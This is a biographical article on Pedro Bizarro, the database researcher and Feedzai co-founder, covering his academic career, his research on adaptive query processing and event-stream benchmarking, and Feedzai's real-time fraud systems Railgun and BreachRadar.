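# Pedro Bizarro: Database Researcher, Co-founder and Chief Science Officer of Feedzai

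## Career, academic posts and public recognition

Pedro Bizarro is a Portuguese computer scientist who co-founded the fraud-detection company Feedzai and leads its research department as Chief Science Officer. He spent about ten years in academic research, mostly on databases, before moving into business, and he has held teaching posts while working at Feedzai.

Feedzai sells software that banks, payment companies and retailers use to identify likely fraud while a payment is being made. Mastercard, a partner of the company, said in February 2025 that Feedzai's platform helped protect consumers and financial institutions in over 90 countries. In October 2025 Feedzai announced a valuation of $2 billion. It also announced a framework agreement with the European Central Bank, which had ranked it first among the bidders to supply fraud detection for the planned digital euro. Liang (2026) reported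 in *Feedzai to help secure Canada's real-time payments launch* that the company's risk scoring will go into the systems behind Canada's new instant payments.

### What happens to one card payment

A single card purchase can introduce most of the technical terms used in Bizarro's career. Suppose a woman taps her card for €45 in a Madrid shop, twenty minutes after someone used the same card to pay a merchant in Lisbon. Her bank has a fraction of a second to approve or refuse the payment.

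The bank could start with a query, or request, to its database for every payment made with the card in the past month. *Adaptive Query Processing*, Bizarro's doctoral thesis (2006), explains that a person writing a query in SQL, the standard database language, specifies what information is needed, and the database determines how to fetch it. The database might read the whole table of payments, or it might use an index to go straight to the payments for this card. It chooses a sequence of operations, called the query plan, by estimating how much work each alternative would take. A bad estimate can make the answer arrive far too late for the woman at the till.

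A query of this sort searches stored records and then finishes. But payments keep arriving, from this card and millions of others, and a sequence of records that the bank must process as they arrive is called a data stream. A query on a stream keeps running as new data comes in. It might count how many times each card has been used in the last ten minutes, and every new payment changes the count for some card. Two important measures of a system that runs such queries are latency, the delay between an event's arrival and the system's answer, and throughput, the number of events the system processes per unit of time.

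Complex event processing (CEP) is software that looks for patterns across such streams and reports them quickly. Mendes, Bizarro and Marques (2009) wrote that it filters and correlates events, computes totals, detects patterns, spots trends and raises alerts, all on endless streams and with the events held in main memory. In the example, the two payments are odd only as a pair, because nobody travels from Lisbon to Madrid in twenty minutes. When Bizarro took up the subject, arbitrage companies, which trade on price differences between markets, were among the developers of the first CEP products, but CEP also had uses outside finance. The description of the project he worked under, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, includes radio tags that locate a lost child in an amusement park before the parents have reported the child missing.

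A fraud score then combines the pattern with the amount, the shop, the card's history and other data into one number for how risky the payment looks. On a scale up to 1,000, for example, the Madrid purchase might score 870. The bank chooses the threshold above which it blocks a payment or passes it to a human reviewer. Feedzai began selling a ready-made score to banks in June 2026 and, citing its own figure, advertised a fourfold improvement in detection "from day one" (Feedzai, 2026).

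If the Lisbon charge was only an automatic subscription renewal, the woman in Madrid is a legitimate customer whose card was refused, which is a false positive. Such errors are hard to avoid because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. It stops 90 frauds and flags 999 honest payments, about eleven for every fraud caught. Raising the threshold for flagging a payment reduces false positives but lets more fraud through.

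### Degrees and academic posts

Bizarro completed his first degree, a five-year *licenciatura* in informatics engineering, at the University of Coimbra in February 1998. He earned a master's from the New University of Lisbon in September 2001, then a second master's in May 2004 and a doctorate in August 2006, both from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The months come from his old Coimbra staff page, *Pedro Bizarro*. Two Lisbon professors later listed the same four degrees and years when they proposed hiring him.

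His first papers, in 1998, were about JWARP, a library for running parallel simulations in the Java programming language. He had moved to databases by 2000. CISUC, Coimbra's informatics research centre, lists five short pieces by him between 2000 and 2002 for a newsletter for Oracle database professionals, and two papers with Henrique Madeira on data warehouses, the large databases organisations keep for analysis.

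Bizarro went to Wisconsin on a Fulbright scholarship in 2001, and his adviser there was the database researcher David DeWitt. His thesis is on adaptive query processing, which means changing how a query runs while it is running. In the acknowledgments, he wrote that DeWitt gave him "almost free reign to do what I pleased". He also thanked Madeira and Paulo Marques as his "future colleagues" at Coimbra, so his return to Portugal was already arranged when he finished.

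At Coimbra he became *professor auxiliar*, equivalent to an assistant professor. He was publishing from the department by 2007, when he announced, in *BiCEP*, a project to benchmark CEP systems. He also led a four-person study for the European Space Agency on virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run several simulated ones. The study examined whether faults and slowdowns in one simulated machine could be isolated from the others well enough for mission-critical ground-control software.

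Bizarro's Carnegie Mellon title dates from the same period. He was a visiting professor on a master's in software engineering that Carnegie Mellon and Coimbra ran as a dual degree, so the post may not have required a move to the United States. CompassList's *Pedro Bizarro*, a profile on a site about start-ups, describes him as teaching there "occasionally".

Feedzai began while Bizarro was on the Coimbra staff. According to the European Commission's account of his research grant, he and two partners founded the company in late 2008, though sources differ on the year. One partner was Nuno Sebastião, who had once been his student, according to CompassList.

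The end date of the Coimbra post is much less clear. According to CompassList, he spent five years at the university and has worked full-time at Feedzai since 2008. He finished his doctorate in August 2006, so both can be true only if the two jobs overlapped or the five years include earlier teaching. He listed both roles on his staff page. *Performance Evaluation and Benchmarking of Event Processing Systems* (Mendes, 2013), a Coimbra doctoral thesis from September 2013, still names him as a supervisor affiliated with the University of Coimbra, but supervisors often continue to advise a student after leaving a university's employment.

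Feedzai's website does not make clear whether or when Bizarro stopped teaching. In December 2024, Feedzai's *Pedro Bizarro* still described him in the present tense as an assistant professor at Coimbra and a visiting professor at Carnegie Mellon. The organisers of a 2025 technology conference copied this wording in HumanX's *Pedro Bizarro*. By August 2026, Feedzai had removed Coimbra from its *Pedro Bizarro* and wrote that he "has been" a visiting professor at Carnegie Mellon. He probably stopped teaching long before the company edited the biography, since his last Coimbra publications are from 2013.

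Bizarro's current academic affiliation is with Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. On 19 May 2023, Monteiro and Nunes (2023), in *Proposta de Contratação de Pedro Bizarro como PAS Convidado a 5%*, proposed hiring him as an invited associate professor at 5% of full time, roughly one working day a month. They based their case more on his years at Feedzai than on his degrees, describing the knowledge of real-time learning systems he had built up there as "probably unique in Portugal". He had also offered them a syllabus for a course on advanced topics in real-time learning systems, which they planned to run first for doctoral students. The document is only a proposal, but Feedzai has since described him as an invited visiting professor at the school, so he was presumably appointed.

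Bizarro's connection to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is the least well documented part of his biography. Feedzai's *Pedro Bizarro*, a page for event organisers looking for speakers, states that he "has worked with CERN" but gives no date or role. The only further detail comes from me.sh's *Pedro Bizarro*, an undated profile on a networking site, which lists him as a summer student there and a summer intern at Microsoft Research. He mentioned neither in the career outline on his Coimbra page. Feedzai's wording may refer to a student placement, a much smaller role than a research collaboration, but these sources don't confirm it.

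### Funding, prizes, talks and memberships

Bizarro's best-documented recognition is the competitive funding he won. Fulbright, the US government's exchange programme, supported him from 2001 to 2006, and in his thesis he thanked the two people at its Portuguese office who interviewed and selected him. Portugal's national science foundation, the University of Coimbra and a grant from the US National Science Foundation helped pay for his doctorate. By 2009 he was a reviewer for the Portuguese Fulbright programme.

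The second award was a Marie Curie International Reintegration Grant, an EU scheme to help European researchers abroad return home and build a team. CORDIS's *Final Activity Report Summary* names Bizarro as the recipient and dates the award to 2006. The University of Coimbra was the coordinating institution. CISUC's *BiCEP* gives a budget of €80,000 and dates of June 2007 to January 2008. The end date looks wrong, or at least incomplete, because the final summary lists conference papers from 2009 among the results. By then he had two doctoral and five master's students. Some biographies, including FF News' *Pedro Bizarro*, shorten the award to "Marie Curie Fellow", which is imprecise about its type.

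Those biographies also call him the winner of the BES Innovation National Competition, a yearly Portuguese award that the bank BES organised with 11 universities, the national science foundation and several media companies. According to CORDIS, the winner was SICU, a system for monitoring intensive care patients that came out of his Coimbra project, with collaborators at Oracle, a Utah medical centre and the Whitehead/MIT genome centre. SICU won both its category and the overall award, for more than 60,000 in prizes (presumably euros). The award therefore recognised a team's work on a medical system, not Feedzai's fraud software. The CORDIS summary is full of praise for the project and was probably written by someone involved in it, but there is no obvious reason to doubt so specific a claim.

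Bizarro spoke at TEDx Lisbon in 2010 and linked to the recording on his staff page, inviting visitors "to see what moves me". TEDx events run under licence from TED, and local organisers choose the speakers. TEDxLisboa dates its own founding to 2010, which would put him at its first edition. *SWITCH Conference, Coimbra*, a listener's notes published on Climb to the Stars, describes another of his talks from those years. He asked what a traffic jam, a nasty energy bill and a heart attack have in common, and answered that the right person with the right information at the right moment can sometimes prevent all of them.

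Memberships carry less weight, and three of them recur in his biographies.

- **World Economic Forum.** Feedzai describes him as a "Member of the Global Innovator Programme". The listing in World Economic Forum's *Feedzai* is for the company and does not name him, so this looks like a corporate membership that he represents. Neither page mentions a fee.
- **Forbes Technology Council.** This one is personal, and Feedzai's speaker page puts it in the past ("has been an official member"). Forbes has described its councils as invitation-only and fee-based, so a seat is something between a professional network and a subscription. It is not a prize.
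- **IEEE Algorithmic Bias Working Group.** The IEEE is the international engineers' association, and the group wrote a standard on unwanted bias in algorithms, which IEEE has published as IEEE 7003-2024. While the work was under way, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) told readers that the group was open to anyone who wanted to join. Membership shows an interest in the subject, some years before Feedzai published its TRUST Framework of principles for responsible AI, but it involved no selection, and what Bizarro contributed to the text is unknown.

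His service to his research field is probably better evidence of his standing among colleagues. Tech.co's *Pedro Bizarro* lists him as a founding member of the Event Processing Technical Society, an international group for CEP researchers and vendors, and from 2008 he co-led its working group on use cases. He refereed for the *VLDB Journal*, a leading database journal, and reviewed a cloud-computing project for the European Commission from 2009 to 2011.

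Several honours mentioned alongside his name went to Feedzai, not to him, including a place on Fast Company magazine's list of the most innovative companies of 2026.

### Publications and patents

Feedzai credits Bizarro as co-author of more than 100 scientific publications and more than 90 patent applications. CISUC lists 33 publications from 1998 to 2013, a few of them versions of the same work, and ML Anthology, an independent index of machine-learning papers, lists 14 from 2020 to 2026 under *Bizarro, Pedro*, for a total of 47 entries. The rest could easily date from the years between the two lists or have appeared in venues that neither covers, so the company's publication count is plausible but unconfirmed.

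A patent application is a request that an examiner may refuse, and one invention can generate several applications. TREA's patent directory page, *Pedro Gustavo Santos Rodrigues Bizarro*, lists 18 granted US patents that name Bizarro as an inventor, issued between 2019 and 2025 and all held by Feedzai. Four titles appear twice, which leaves 14 distinct ones. He is the first-named inventor on one, a 2021 patent on managing computer memory during real-time fraud analysis.

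Bizarro is the first author of everything on the Coimbra list up to 2002. He later appears last on 12 of the 14 machine-learning papers, the position that research groups in that field usually give to the senior person who supervises the work. His own contribution is therefore easiest to identify in the early database research, especially the thesis.

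## Research on database queries and event streams

Bizarro's doctoral thesis is about a weakness in how databases choose query plans. The optimizer, the part of the database that chooses the plan, needs to know roughly how many records each step will produce, which it usually estimates from stored statistics. When a statistic is missing, the optimizer relies on assumptions, typically that values are evenly spread and that columns are unrelated.

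Suppose a table lists a million cars, of which 10% are Hondas and 2% are Civics, and someone asks for every Honda Civic. An optimizer that treats make and model as unrelated multiplies the two percentages and estimates 2,000 cars. Every Civic is a Honda, so the correct number is 20,000. If the query also looks up those cars' accidents, the optimizer bases its next estimate on the wrong number and may add a new error. Bizarro cited earlier work showing that errors grow exponentially as the optimizer derives estimates from other estimates, and an IBM paper that reported errors of more than a millionfold in real data.

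Storing more statistics has limited benefit because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of tables and columns. Bizarro's four techniques let the database adjust a query's plan using information gathered from the data while the query runs, or from earlier runs of the same query.

Bizarro later worked on data streams, but his thesis is mainly about ordinary databases, where the data is static and the optimizer has too little information about it. He mentioned streams whose properties change during a long-running query, but wrote that the thesis would not address them in depth. The main exception to this focus on ordinary databases is content-based routing, which he built into TelegraphCQ, a stream system from Berkeley. Even there, he was mainly interested in how records differ from each other at a given moment, and adapting to change over time was secondary.

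### Content-based routing

TelegraphCQ already had a component called an eddy, which sends each record through a set of filters until one drops it or it has passed them all. The eddy keeps measuring each filter's selectivity, the fraction of records it lets through. It sends records first to the filters that drop the most, because a record dropped early needs no further work. At any moment, nearly all records from one source take the same route.

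A single route can be wasteful. One of Bizarro's examples is a warehouse full of sensors and a query for places that are warmer than 20°C but not brightly lit. Sensors near windows are likely to fail the light test, and sensors in interior rooms are more likely to fail the temperature test. The best first test therefore depends on where the sensor is. Content-based routing finds such patterns automatically:

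1. The system picks one filter to study. It sends 6% of incoming records to that filter before any other and notes which ones pass, until it has 150 results.
2. It takes each field of the records in turn, such as location or hour, and divides the field's values into 24 groups. It then calculates how well the group predicts whether a record passes.
3. If the best field scores above a set threshold, the system stores a separate selectivity for each of that field's groups. Otherwise it keeps using the filter's overall selectivity.
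4. For every new record, it looks up the selectivities that apply to this record and chooses the filter with the lowest.
5. After each result it updates the stored selectivity, giving 95% weight to the old value and 5% to the new result. Meanwhile it moves on to study the next filter.

The score in the second step is the gain ratio, a measure from machine learning. It is based on entropy, which measures the uncertainty about whether a record will pass the filter. For a filter with selectivity σ, the entropy is −σ log₂ σ − (1 − σ) log₂(1 − σ), which is highest at σ = 0.5 and zero when the filter passes everything or nothing. The system subtracts the average entropy within the groups from the overall entropy, then divides by a term that corrects for how finely the field splits the data.

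Example 2.3 in the thesis has three filters, O1, O2 and O3, which all cost the same to run. A field A takes the values a, b and c equally often, with these selectivities:

| Value of A | σ1 | σ2 | σ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 32% | 10% | 55% |
| b | 31% | 20% | 65% |
| c | 27% | 90% | 60% |
| Overall | 30% | 40% | 60% |

The best order based on the overall figures is O1, O2, O3. But O2 drops almost everything when A is a or b, and almost nothing when A is c. Bizarro therefore gave O2, O1, O3 as the better order for a and b, and O1, O3, O2 for c.

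The saving is easy to calculate if the filters are independent within each class. Every record goes through the first filter, a fraction σ1 reaches the second, and a fraction σ1σ2 reaches the third, so the expected number of operations per record is 1 + σ1 + σ1σ2. For a different filter order, the subscripts change to match.

| Value of A | One order for all records | Order chosen for the class |
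|---|---|---|
| a | 1 + 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 1.352 | 1 + 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 1.132 |
| b | 1 + 0.31 + 0.31 × 0.20 = 1.372 | 1 + 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.31 = 1.262 |
| c | 1 + 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.90 = 1.513 | 1 + 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 1.432 |
| Average | about 1.41 | about 1.28 |

That is roughly 10% fewer operations per record. The thesis lists gain ratios of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.37 for the three filters in this example, but these look like a mistake, because its own formulas, applied to the table, give about 0.001, 0.26 and 0.003. The recalculated ratios still support the conclusion that O2 is the filter for which A matters, and O2's ratio now exceeds the other two by a much larger factor.

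Bizarro compared the method with the ordinary eddy. With artificial data, he could control how much the classes differed. In the most favourable case, with eight joins (operations that match records from two tables), the system made 67.8% fewer routing decisions. He reported that the largest reduction in running time was 35%.

The gains on real data were much smaller. He ran 50 randomly generated queries on 2.2 million readings from 54 sensors in an Intel laboratory at Berkeley. On average, the queries needed 8% fewer routing decisions and 5% less time, results he called "positive but modest". One reason was that TelegraphCQ spent much of its time on work unrelated to routing. The other was that, for 57.2% of the time, the filters passed either nearly everything or nearly nothing, which left little to learn. When he made the filters artificially slower, the queries saved more time.

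Routing and learning took 4–5% of the running time, about the same as in the ordinary eddy. For a query with only one filter, where no routing decision can help, the method was about 0.8% slower. Given the results on the sensor data, this low overhead is probably the best argument for the method, because a database could leave it switched on with very little slowdown.

Bizarro wrote the 2005 routing paper with Shivnath Babu, David DeWitt and Jennifer Widom, a Stanford database researcher, according to *Publications*, a page on his old Wisconsin site. Babu worked with him on three papers in eight months and is the first author of the one on Rio, the second technique in the thesis.

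### Rio, SHARP and progressive parametric optimization

Rio prepares for wrong estimates before a query starts. Some earlier databases could stop a query when an estimate turned out wrong and choose a new plan, but they began with an ordinary optimizer's plan and threw away unfinished work when they changed it.

In one of the thesis's examples, a database with 200 MB of memory has to join two sets of records by loading one into memory and reading the other against it. One set is 160 MB, and that figure is reliable. The database estimates the other at 150 MB, but it is actually 300 MB. An ordinary optimizer chooses to load the set that looks smaller, so the database runs out of memory and has to go through the data twice. Loading the 160 MB set would have avoided this, because it fits in memory whatever the size of the other set.

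Rio finds the safe choice by replacing each estimate with a range. It grades the uncertainty of an estimate from 0 to 6, based on how the optimizer made the estimate. For an estimate E with grade U, the range runs from E(1 − 0.1U) to E(1 + 0.2U). The doubtful 150 MB estimate has a grade of 5, so its range is 75 to 300 MB. Rio then looks for a plan whose cost stays within about 20% of the best at the low, estimated and high values. If it finds none, it looks for several plans that begin with the same work, runs that shared part, measures a 1% random sample and picks the plan that fits the measurements.

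Bizarro reported that Rio was up to three times faster than an earlier re-optimizer, which the team had reimplemented from IBM's published method. In one query with two wrong estimates, the older method kept changing plans and took 690 seconds, while Rio took 328. Planning took about three times as long as in an ordinary database but made up less than 1.7% of the total time for the larger queries. He acknowledged that nobody knew how often complex queries would have plans that Rio could switch between, and that such a switch could not fix a bad join order.

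SHARP, which he developed with DeWitt, can change the join order. It handles queries that join one central table to several others, such as sales to customers, products and shops. SHARP samples some records to select which table to read through first, then routes that table's records through the joins in whatever order is working best. Eddies had done something similar for streams, but they needed all the joins to fit in memory. SHARP can process tables much larger than memory, though it works only for certain shapes of query.

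The fourth technique, progressive parametric query optimization, is for queries that a program runs repeatedly with different values. A shop's system might look up all sales in a given town, and the best plan for Lisbon may be a poor one for a village. Earlier researchers had proposed working out the best plan for every possible value in advance, which wastes effort if most values never come up. Bizarro's version stores plans as queries arrive and reuses them for similar values, so it can often skip the optimizer. He tested two variants on runs of 10,000 queries with Microsoft's SQL Server 2005. One variant came with guarantees about how far a reused plan could be from the best.

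### BiCEP and FINCoS

At Coimbra, Bizarro turned to systems that process data as it arrives, a subject his thesis had mostly left aside. His BiCEP project aimed to produce a benchmark for complex event processing (CEP) engines, a standard workload that anyone could use to compare them. Companies and universities were building these engines from very different older technologies. In his 2007 CISUC paper, he complained that the engines had no common terminology, query language, data format or benchmark.

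The paper presents a plan and no results. Besides throughput and response time, Bizarro wanted to measure how an engine handles sudden bursts of events and whether it can share work between similar queries. For instance, a trading firm may run thousands of rules on the same share, differing only in the price at which each customer wants to sell.

In his early remarks on fraud, Bizarro listed suspicious credit-card purchases among the patterns a CEP engine might look for, but he did not yet treat card fraud as a problem that needs an answer during the payment. In the CISUC paper's comparison of response times, financial trading needs milliseconds, health monitoring needs seconds, and fraud detection can take "minutes or more". By 2013 Mendes, whose thesis Bizarro supervised, was citing fraud detection as an application that needs an answer in a few milliseconds. Bizarro had co-founded Feedzai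 in between, which may explain the change.

Another of Bizarro's remarks from 2007 was closer to what came later. Existing engines searched for exactly specified patterns, so he expected no false positives from them. He predicted that engines would start searching for approximate matches and forecasting events, and that benchmarks would then have to count wrong answers as well as measure speed.

The project's first product was a testing tool, FINCoS, which Marcelo Mendes, Bizarro and Paulo Marques began in late 2007. One part generates events and sends them to the engine, and another collects the answers. Adapters translate events into each engine's format, so the same test can run on different engines. Mendes, Bizarro and Marques explained in their 2013 paper *FINCoS* that users can create artificial events or replay their own data.

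Some engines accept every event immediately and queue it, while others make the sender wait when they are busy. If latency is measured only from when the event is finally sent, the result leaves out that wait. FINCoS can measure latency from when the event was due to be sent, which includes the waiting time in both cases.

### The 2009 test of three engines

Mendes, Bizarro and Marques (2009) used FINCoS to test three engines, which they called X, Y and Z. Licence terms prevented them from naming the two commercial products. Mendes said the third was the open-source engine Esper, but did not say which letter it had. It was probably Y, since he described reading Y's code.

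The test of sudden bursts is the most relevant to payments. The team increased the event rate until an engine was using about 75% of its processor, and held that rate for five minutes. They then raised the rate to 1.5 times that level for ten seconds and watched the engine recover.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum latency | 4.7 s | 1.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Increase in latency at the peak | 82.8 times | 57.4 times | 5.9 times |
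| Recovery time | 43 s | 1.3 s | 1.5 s |

If processor use rises in proportion to the number of events, the burst requires about 112% of the engine's capacity and leaves about 1.25 seconds of work waiting after ten seconds. Y and Z came close to that delay, so they behaved roughly as any overloaded machine would. X did far worse, and a bank using it would have had slow answers for most of a minute after a ten-second burst. Mendes linked this to the way X accepts events into a queue while overloaded. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test counted waiting time for all three engines.

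The team set each engine's load at 75% of its own capacity, so slower engines handled fewer events. The figures therefore do not show that Y is the best engine. Z looks the steadiest by increase in latency, presumably because it was slower than Y to begin with.

Other tests gave a completely different ranking. One compared two ways of calculating a running figure, such as a maximum, over the last 500,000 events. Z was the fastest of the three engines, at around 550,000 events per second, when it cleared all the events at once after the set filled up, but it processed only 50 per second when it dropped the oldest event each time a new one arrived. When the team ran many queries at once, only X shared any work between them, and only if the queries were identical.

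Small tests like these are good for finding specific faults. Mendes calculated, for example, that ten minutes of events at 5,000 per second should need about 57 MB of memory. X used 1,553 MB and Y used 3,173 MB, and both ran out of memory at ten times that rate. A vendor could act on such a result, but a bank could learn much less from it because the tests used artificial data, mostly ran a single query on a single machine, and did not name the commercial products.

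The memory problem led to the project's most practical result. Mendes worked with Bizarro and Marques to develop SlideM, a method that moves some stored events to disk. Disks are normally too slow for this kind of work, but when events leave in the order they arrived, that order determines which ones are needed next, so the system can fetch them in time. In a test with 300,000 events per second and an hour of history, about 28 GB of data, SlideM needed only 128 KB of memory for the stored events. The longest delay was under 19 milliseconds.

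### The search for a standard benchmark

The benchmark did not appear until 2013, at the end of Mendes's thesis. It is called Pairs and imitates an investment firm whose analysts run automatic trading strategies on share prices. An engine's score is the amount of work it handles divided by the latency that 99% of its answers stay within. Mendes tried the benchmark on two engines. One scored at most 48. The other reached 250 but could not run the larger versions of the test, because its translated queries exceeded a size limit in Java.

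In 2007, Bizarro expected BiCEP to become a set of small benchmarks for different fields, because trading, health care and fraud detection have different needs. Pairs covers only trading, and Mendes himself thought it unlikely to fill the gap.

Pairs does not seem to have become a standard. Li and Berry (2014), in *CEPBen*, proposed a separate benchmark for the same kind of system only months later. Hesse, Matthies and colleagues (2021), in *ESPBench*, compared their own benchmark for business data streams with five others, but not with BiCEP or Pairs. They would probably have included a recognised standard, though one comparison can't prove that nobody used Pairs.

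SPEC, an industry body that publishes computer performance tests, accepted FINCoS into a collection of peer-reviewed tools. The collection has version 2.4.2, which is dated March 2013 on Google Code, so development probably stopped around the time Mendes finished his doctorate.

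## Founding Feedzai and building its real-time fraud system

Feedzai began with the data-stream research that Bizarro and Paulo Marques were doing at Coimbra. Marques, who had worked with Bizarro on FINCoS and SlideM, said they were getting good results and had done enough projects with industry to see a commercial opportunity. Their friend Nuno Sebastião was finishing an MBA at London Business School and wanted to return to Portugal after years at the European Space Agency. After several conversations, the three decided to start a company. Marques gave this account in *First Start-up Launched Within the Partnership*, a January 2011 article from CMU Portugal, the programme that links Carnegie Mellon with Portuguese universities.

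Bizarro specialized in databases and event streams. Marques had a doctorate in distributed systems (software that runs across many machines) and had managed projects for the space agency, Microsoft Research and Siemens, according to The Org's *Paulo Marques*. Sebastião had led development of the agency's satellite simulation software and had already founded one start-up, according to CompassList's *Nuno Sebastião*. Sebastião became chief executive, and Marques was chief technology officer until May 2022.

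Marques called the Carnegie Mellon connection "critical". He and Bizarro were adjunct professors there, and the title helped when they asked a company to try an unproven technology. The programme's workshops on energy also introduced them to that market.

### From Pulse to fraud detection

Their first product, FeedZai Pulse, was a general tool for analysing data as it arrived. A telephone company could use it to notice unusual network traffic, and an electricity company to look for unexpected losses. By January 2011 the company had 12 full-time engineers. They had built an energy-monitoring system for one customer and were processing bank transactions for two others and telecommunications data for a fourth, though Marques did not mention fraud.

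The founders tried utilities, telecoms and health for about two years before they chose fraud detection, according to *Feedzai: how to build a unicorn* (2021), an article by EDP, the Portuguese energy company that became one of their investors. Sebastião also recalled a whole year without sales, which is hard to reconcile with the customers Marques listed, unless the year came earlier or Sebastião was counting only the fraud product. EDP doesn't explain why they chose fraud. One likely reason is that banks gain a lot from detecting fraud before the money leaves, so they have a reason to pay for low latency.

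Sebastião remembered the first investment as $2 million from four firms, after more than 20 venture capitalists had turned him down in 15 days. CMU Portugal's *Feedzai Achieves Profitability with Application Focus* (2013) describes two rounds. Novabase Capital, Espírito Santo Ventures and EDP Ventures invested $1.9 million in May 2011, and two American firms, SAP Ventures and Data Collective, joined a later round of $2.4 million. Sebastião probably merged the two rounds in memory, since one of the four firms he named was Sapphire Ventures, as SAP Ventures was later called. However, the portfolio page of Armilar, the successor to Espírito Santo Ventures, lists a 2009 investment in Feedzai as well as the one in 2011.

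### The founding date

Feedzai's *Nuno Sebastião* dates the company's founding to 2011, while London Business School's *LBS Alumnus founded Feedzai raises $200M at over $1B valuation* gives 2010. The January 2011 article places Marques's remarks "two years after the creation" of the company, which implies about 2009.

The best evidence is that Feedzai was founded in 2008. *Despacho n.º 6547/2019*, an order in Diário da República in which two members of the Portuguese government approved an investment contract with Feedzai, gives 2008 as the year of incorporation and calls the company a spin-off from the University of Coimbra. Officials preparing a contract of that size probably checked the company's papers, although the order is not an extract from the company register. The European Commission's account of Bizarro's research grant also gives late 2008 as the date he founded the company.

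The founders may have registered a company in 2008, built it up gradually and launched it publicly around 2011, which would explain the later dates. According to CompassList's *Paulo Marques*, Marques worked there full-time from 2009, and according to the same site, Sebastião joined full-time in 2010, both before an "official launch".

CompassList's claim that Bizarro worked full-time at Feedzai from 2008 is doubtful. It would make him the only full-time founder of a company that was a few weeks old. CMU Portugal still described him as a Coimbra faculty member in January 2011, and he was supervising doctoral research at the university. He could have been on leave, since a lecturer on leave keeps the title, but 2008 is more likely the year he co-founded the company than the year he left teaching.

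### Railgun and the problem of moving windows

A fraud score may depend on a card's total spending in the past hour, or on the number of addresses a customer has used in six months. The bank's system must update these figures after a payment arrives and before responding to it.

Feedzai built an engine called Railgun for its real-time fraud system, and Bizarro is the last-named author of both papers about it. Oliveirinha and Gomes (2020) tested an early version on a single machine, and Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues (2021) extended the tests to 50 machines. They wanted 99.9% of answers within 250 milliseconds, exact totals for every payment, and a design that could run across many machines and survive the failure of one.

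Popular stream systems such as Flink met the other requirements but used approximate totals. Suppose a bank blocks a card when it is used for more than four payments in five minutes. An exact system uses a sliding window, which covers the five minutes up to each new payment. Flink and similar systems use hopping windows, which start at fixed times, such as every minute.

A card might make payments at 12:00:50, 12:02:00, 12:03:00, 12:04:00 and 12:05:30. All five fall within 4 minutes and 40 seconds, so the bank should block the last one. But the window from 12:00 to 12:05 contains only the first four, and the window from 12:01 to 12:06 only the last four. No window contains all five, so the rule never takes effect.

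For a window of length w, a hop of s and payments spanning a time d, the system can miss a burst only when d is between w − s and w. If the timing is random, the probability of a miss is 1 − (w − d)/s. In the example, w − d is 20 seconds and s is 60 seconds, so the system would miss two out of three such bursts.

Gomes and colleagues warned that fraudsters could learn the hop and time their attacks around it. For a five-minute rule the advantage is small, because the formula limits it to less than one hop, which is a minute here. It matters more for windows of weeks or months, where these systems need much longer hops. The paper's other argument, that a bank required to follow a rule exactly can't rely on an approximation, is probably stronger for short windows.

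Shorter hops reduce the error but add work. With 60-minute windows, a five-minute hop means maintaining 12 overlapping windows, and a one-second hop means maintaining 3,600. Each payment changes the totals in all of them.

### How Railgun stores and divides the work

For a sliding window, the system keeps one running total per card, adding each new payment and subtracting any that have become too old. It also has to store every payment until it expires, and six months of payments will not fit in memory.

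Railgun builds on SlideM, the 2013 method from Coimbra for keeping events on disk. It collects events into compressed blocks and writes them to disk in order. Each window then needs two reading positions, one for arriving events and one for expiring events, and Railgun loads the next block before either reaches it. A window of several years uses about as much memory as a window of a few seconds, though it takes up more disk space.

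The Madrid card payment from the opening example would pass through the machines like this:

1. A front-end machine receives the payment and publishes one copy for the card's totals and another for the merchant's. Kafka, an open-source messaging system, carries both.
2. Kafka uses the card number to choose where the first copy goes, so all of that card's payments reach the same processor. It sends the second copy according to the merchant.
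3. Each processor stores the payment, updates its totals and removes expired payments from them.
4. The front-end machine collects the results and returns them in one reply.

Backup processors on other machines do the same calculations without replying. If a machine fails, a backup can take over with its totals already up to date.

### What the Railgun tests measured

The team used payment data from a Feedzai client and measured the full delay from sending an event to receiving the totals.

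| What the team varied | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flink's hop, from 5 minutes to 1 second | 500 events per second, 60-minute window | Flink needed hops of at least 1 minute to meet the 250 ms target, and could not keep up with hops of 10 seconds or less |
| Railgun's window, from 5 minutes to 7 days | 500 events per second | Window length made no difference to latency |
| Number of Railgun windows, from 10 to 120 | 500 events per second | Latency rose only near the top of the range, as memory filled up |
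| Number of Railgun machines, from 1 to 50 | 25,000 to 1 million events per second, 5-minute window | Railgun met the 250 ms target throughout |

At full scale, each machine handled 20,000 events per second, 80% of the 25,000 that a machine handled alone. The target allows one answer in a thousand to be late, which could mean 1,000 late answers every second at a million events per second.

The tests support the design, but they never combined its two hardest conditions, a long window and a heavy load. The team ran the seven-day window at 500 events per second and the million-event test with a five-minute window. The measured time also covers only the totals, but a bank has to run its fraud model within the same limit. Gomes and colleagues had not yet shown that Railgun could stay fast when a machine with no stored data took over from a failed one.

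They called the system a prototype but also mentioned keeping three copies of the data "in most of our deployments", so some version may already have been running for customers.

### Tracing stolen cards with BreachRadar

Railgun's totals help a bank judge a payment as it happens. BreachRadar uses cards that thieves have already misused to search for the place where the details were stolen. This could be a vending machine with a hidden card reader or a shop chain whose database has leaked. A bank that finds the place early can replace other customers' cards before anyone misuses them.

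*BreachRadar* (Araujo, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to two sets of real records, each with over a billion transactions. Miguel Araujo was at Carnegie Mellon and a Portuguese research institute, and his four co-authors, including Bizarro, were at Feedzai. The paper cites nothing newer than 2015, so the research was probably done several years before publication.

Counting the defrauded cards at each shop doesn't work, because big shops see more of every kind of card. Percentages mislead too, since a tiny shop can have a high percentage by chance. BreachRadar assumes that thieves stole each card in one place and lets the card divide one unit of blame among all the places where its owner used it. At first it divides the blame equally. It then estimates the probability that a place is compromised as

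θ = (z + α) / (N + α + β),

where z is the blame the place has received and N is the number of cards used there. The team set α to 0.2 and β to 15, which makes every place look safe until there is enough evidence against it. Each card then divides its blame again in proportion to the new probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

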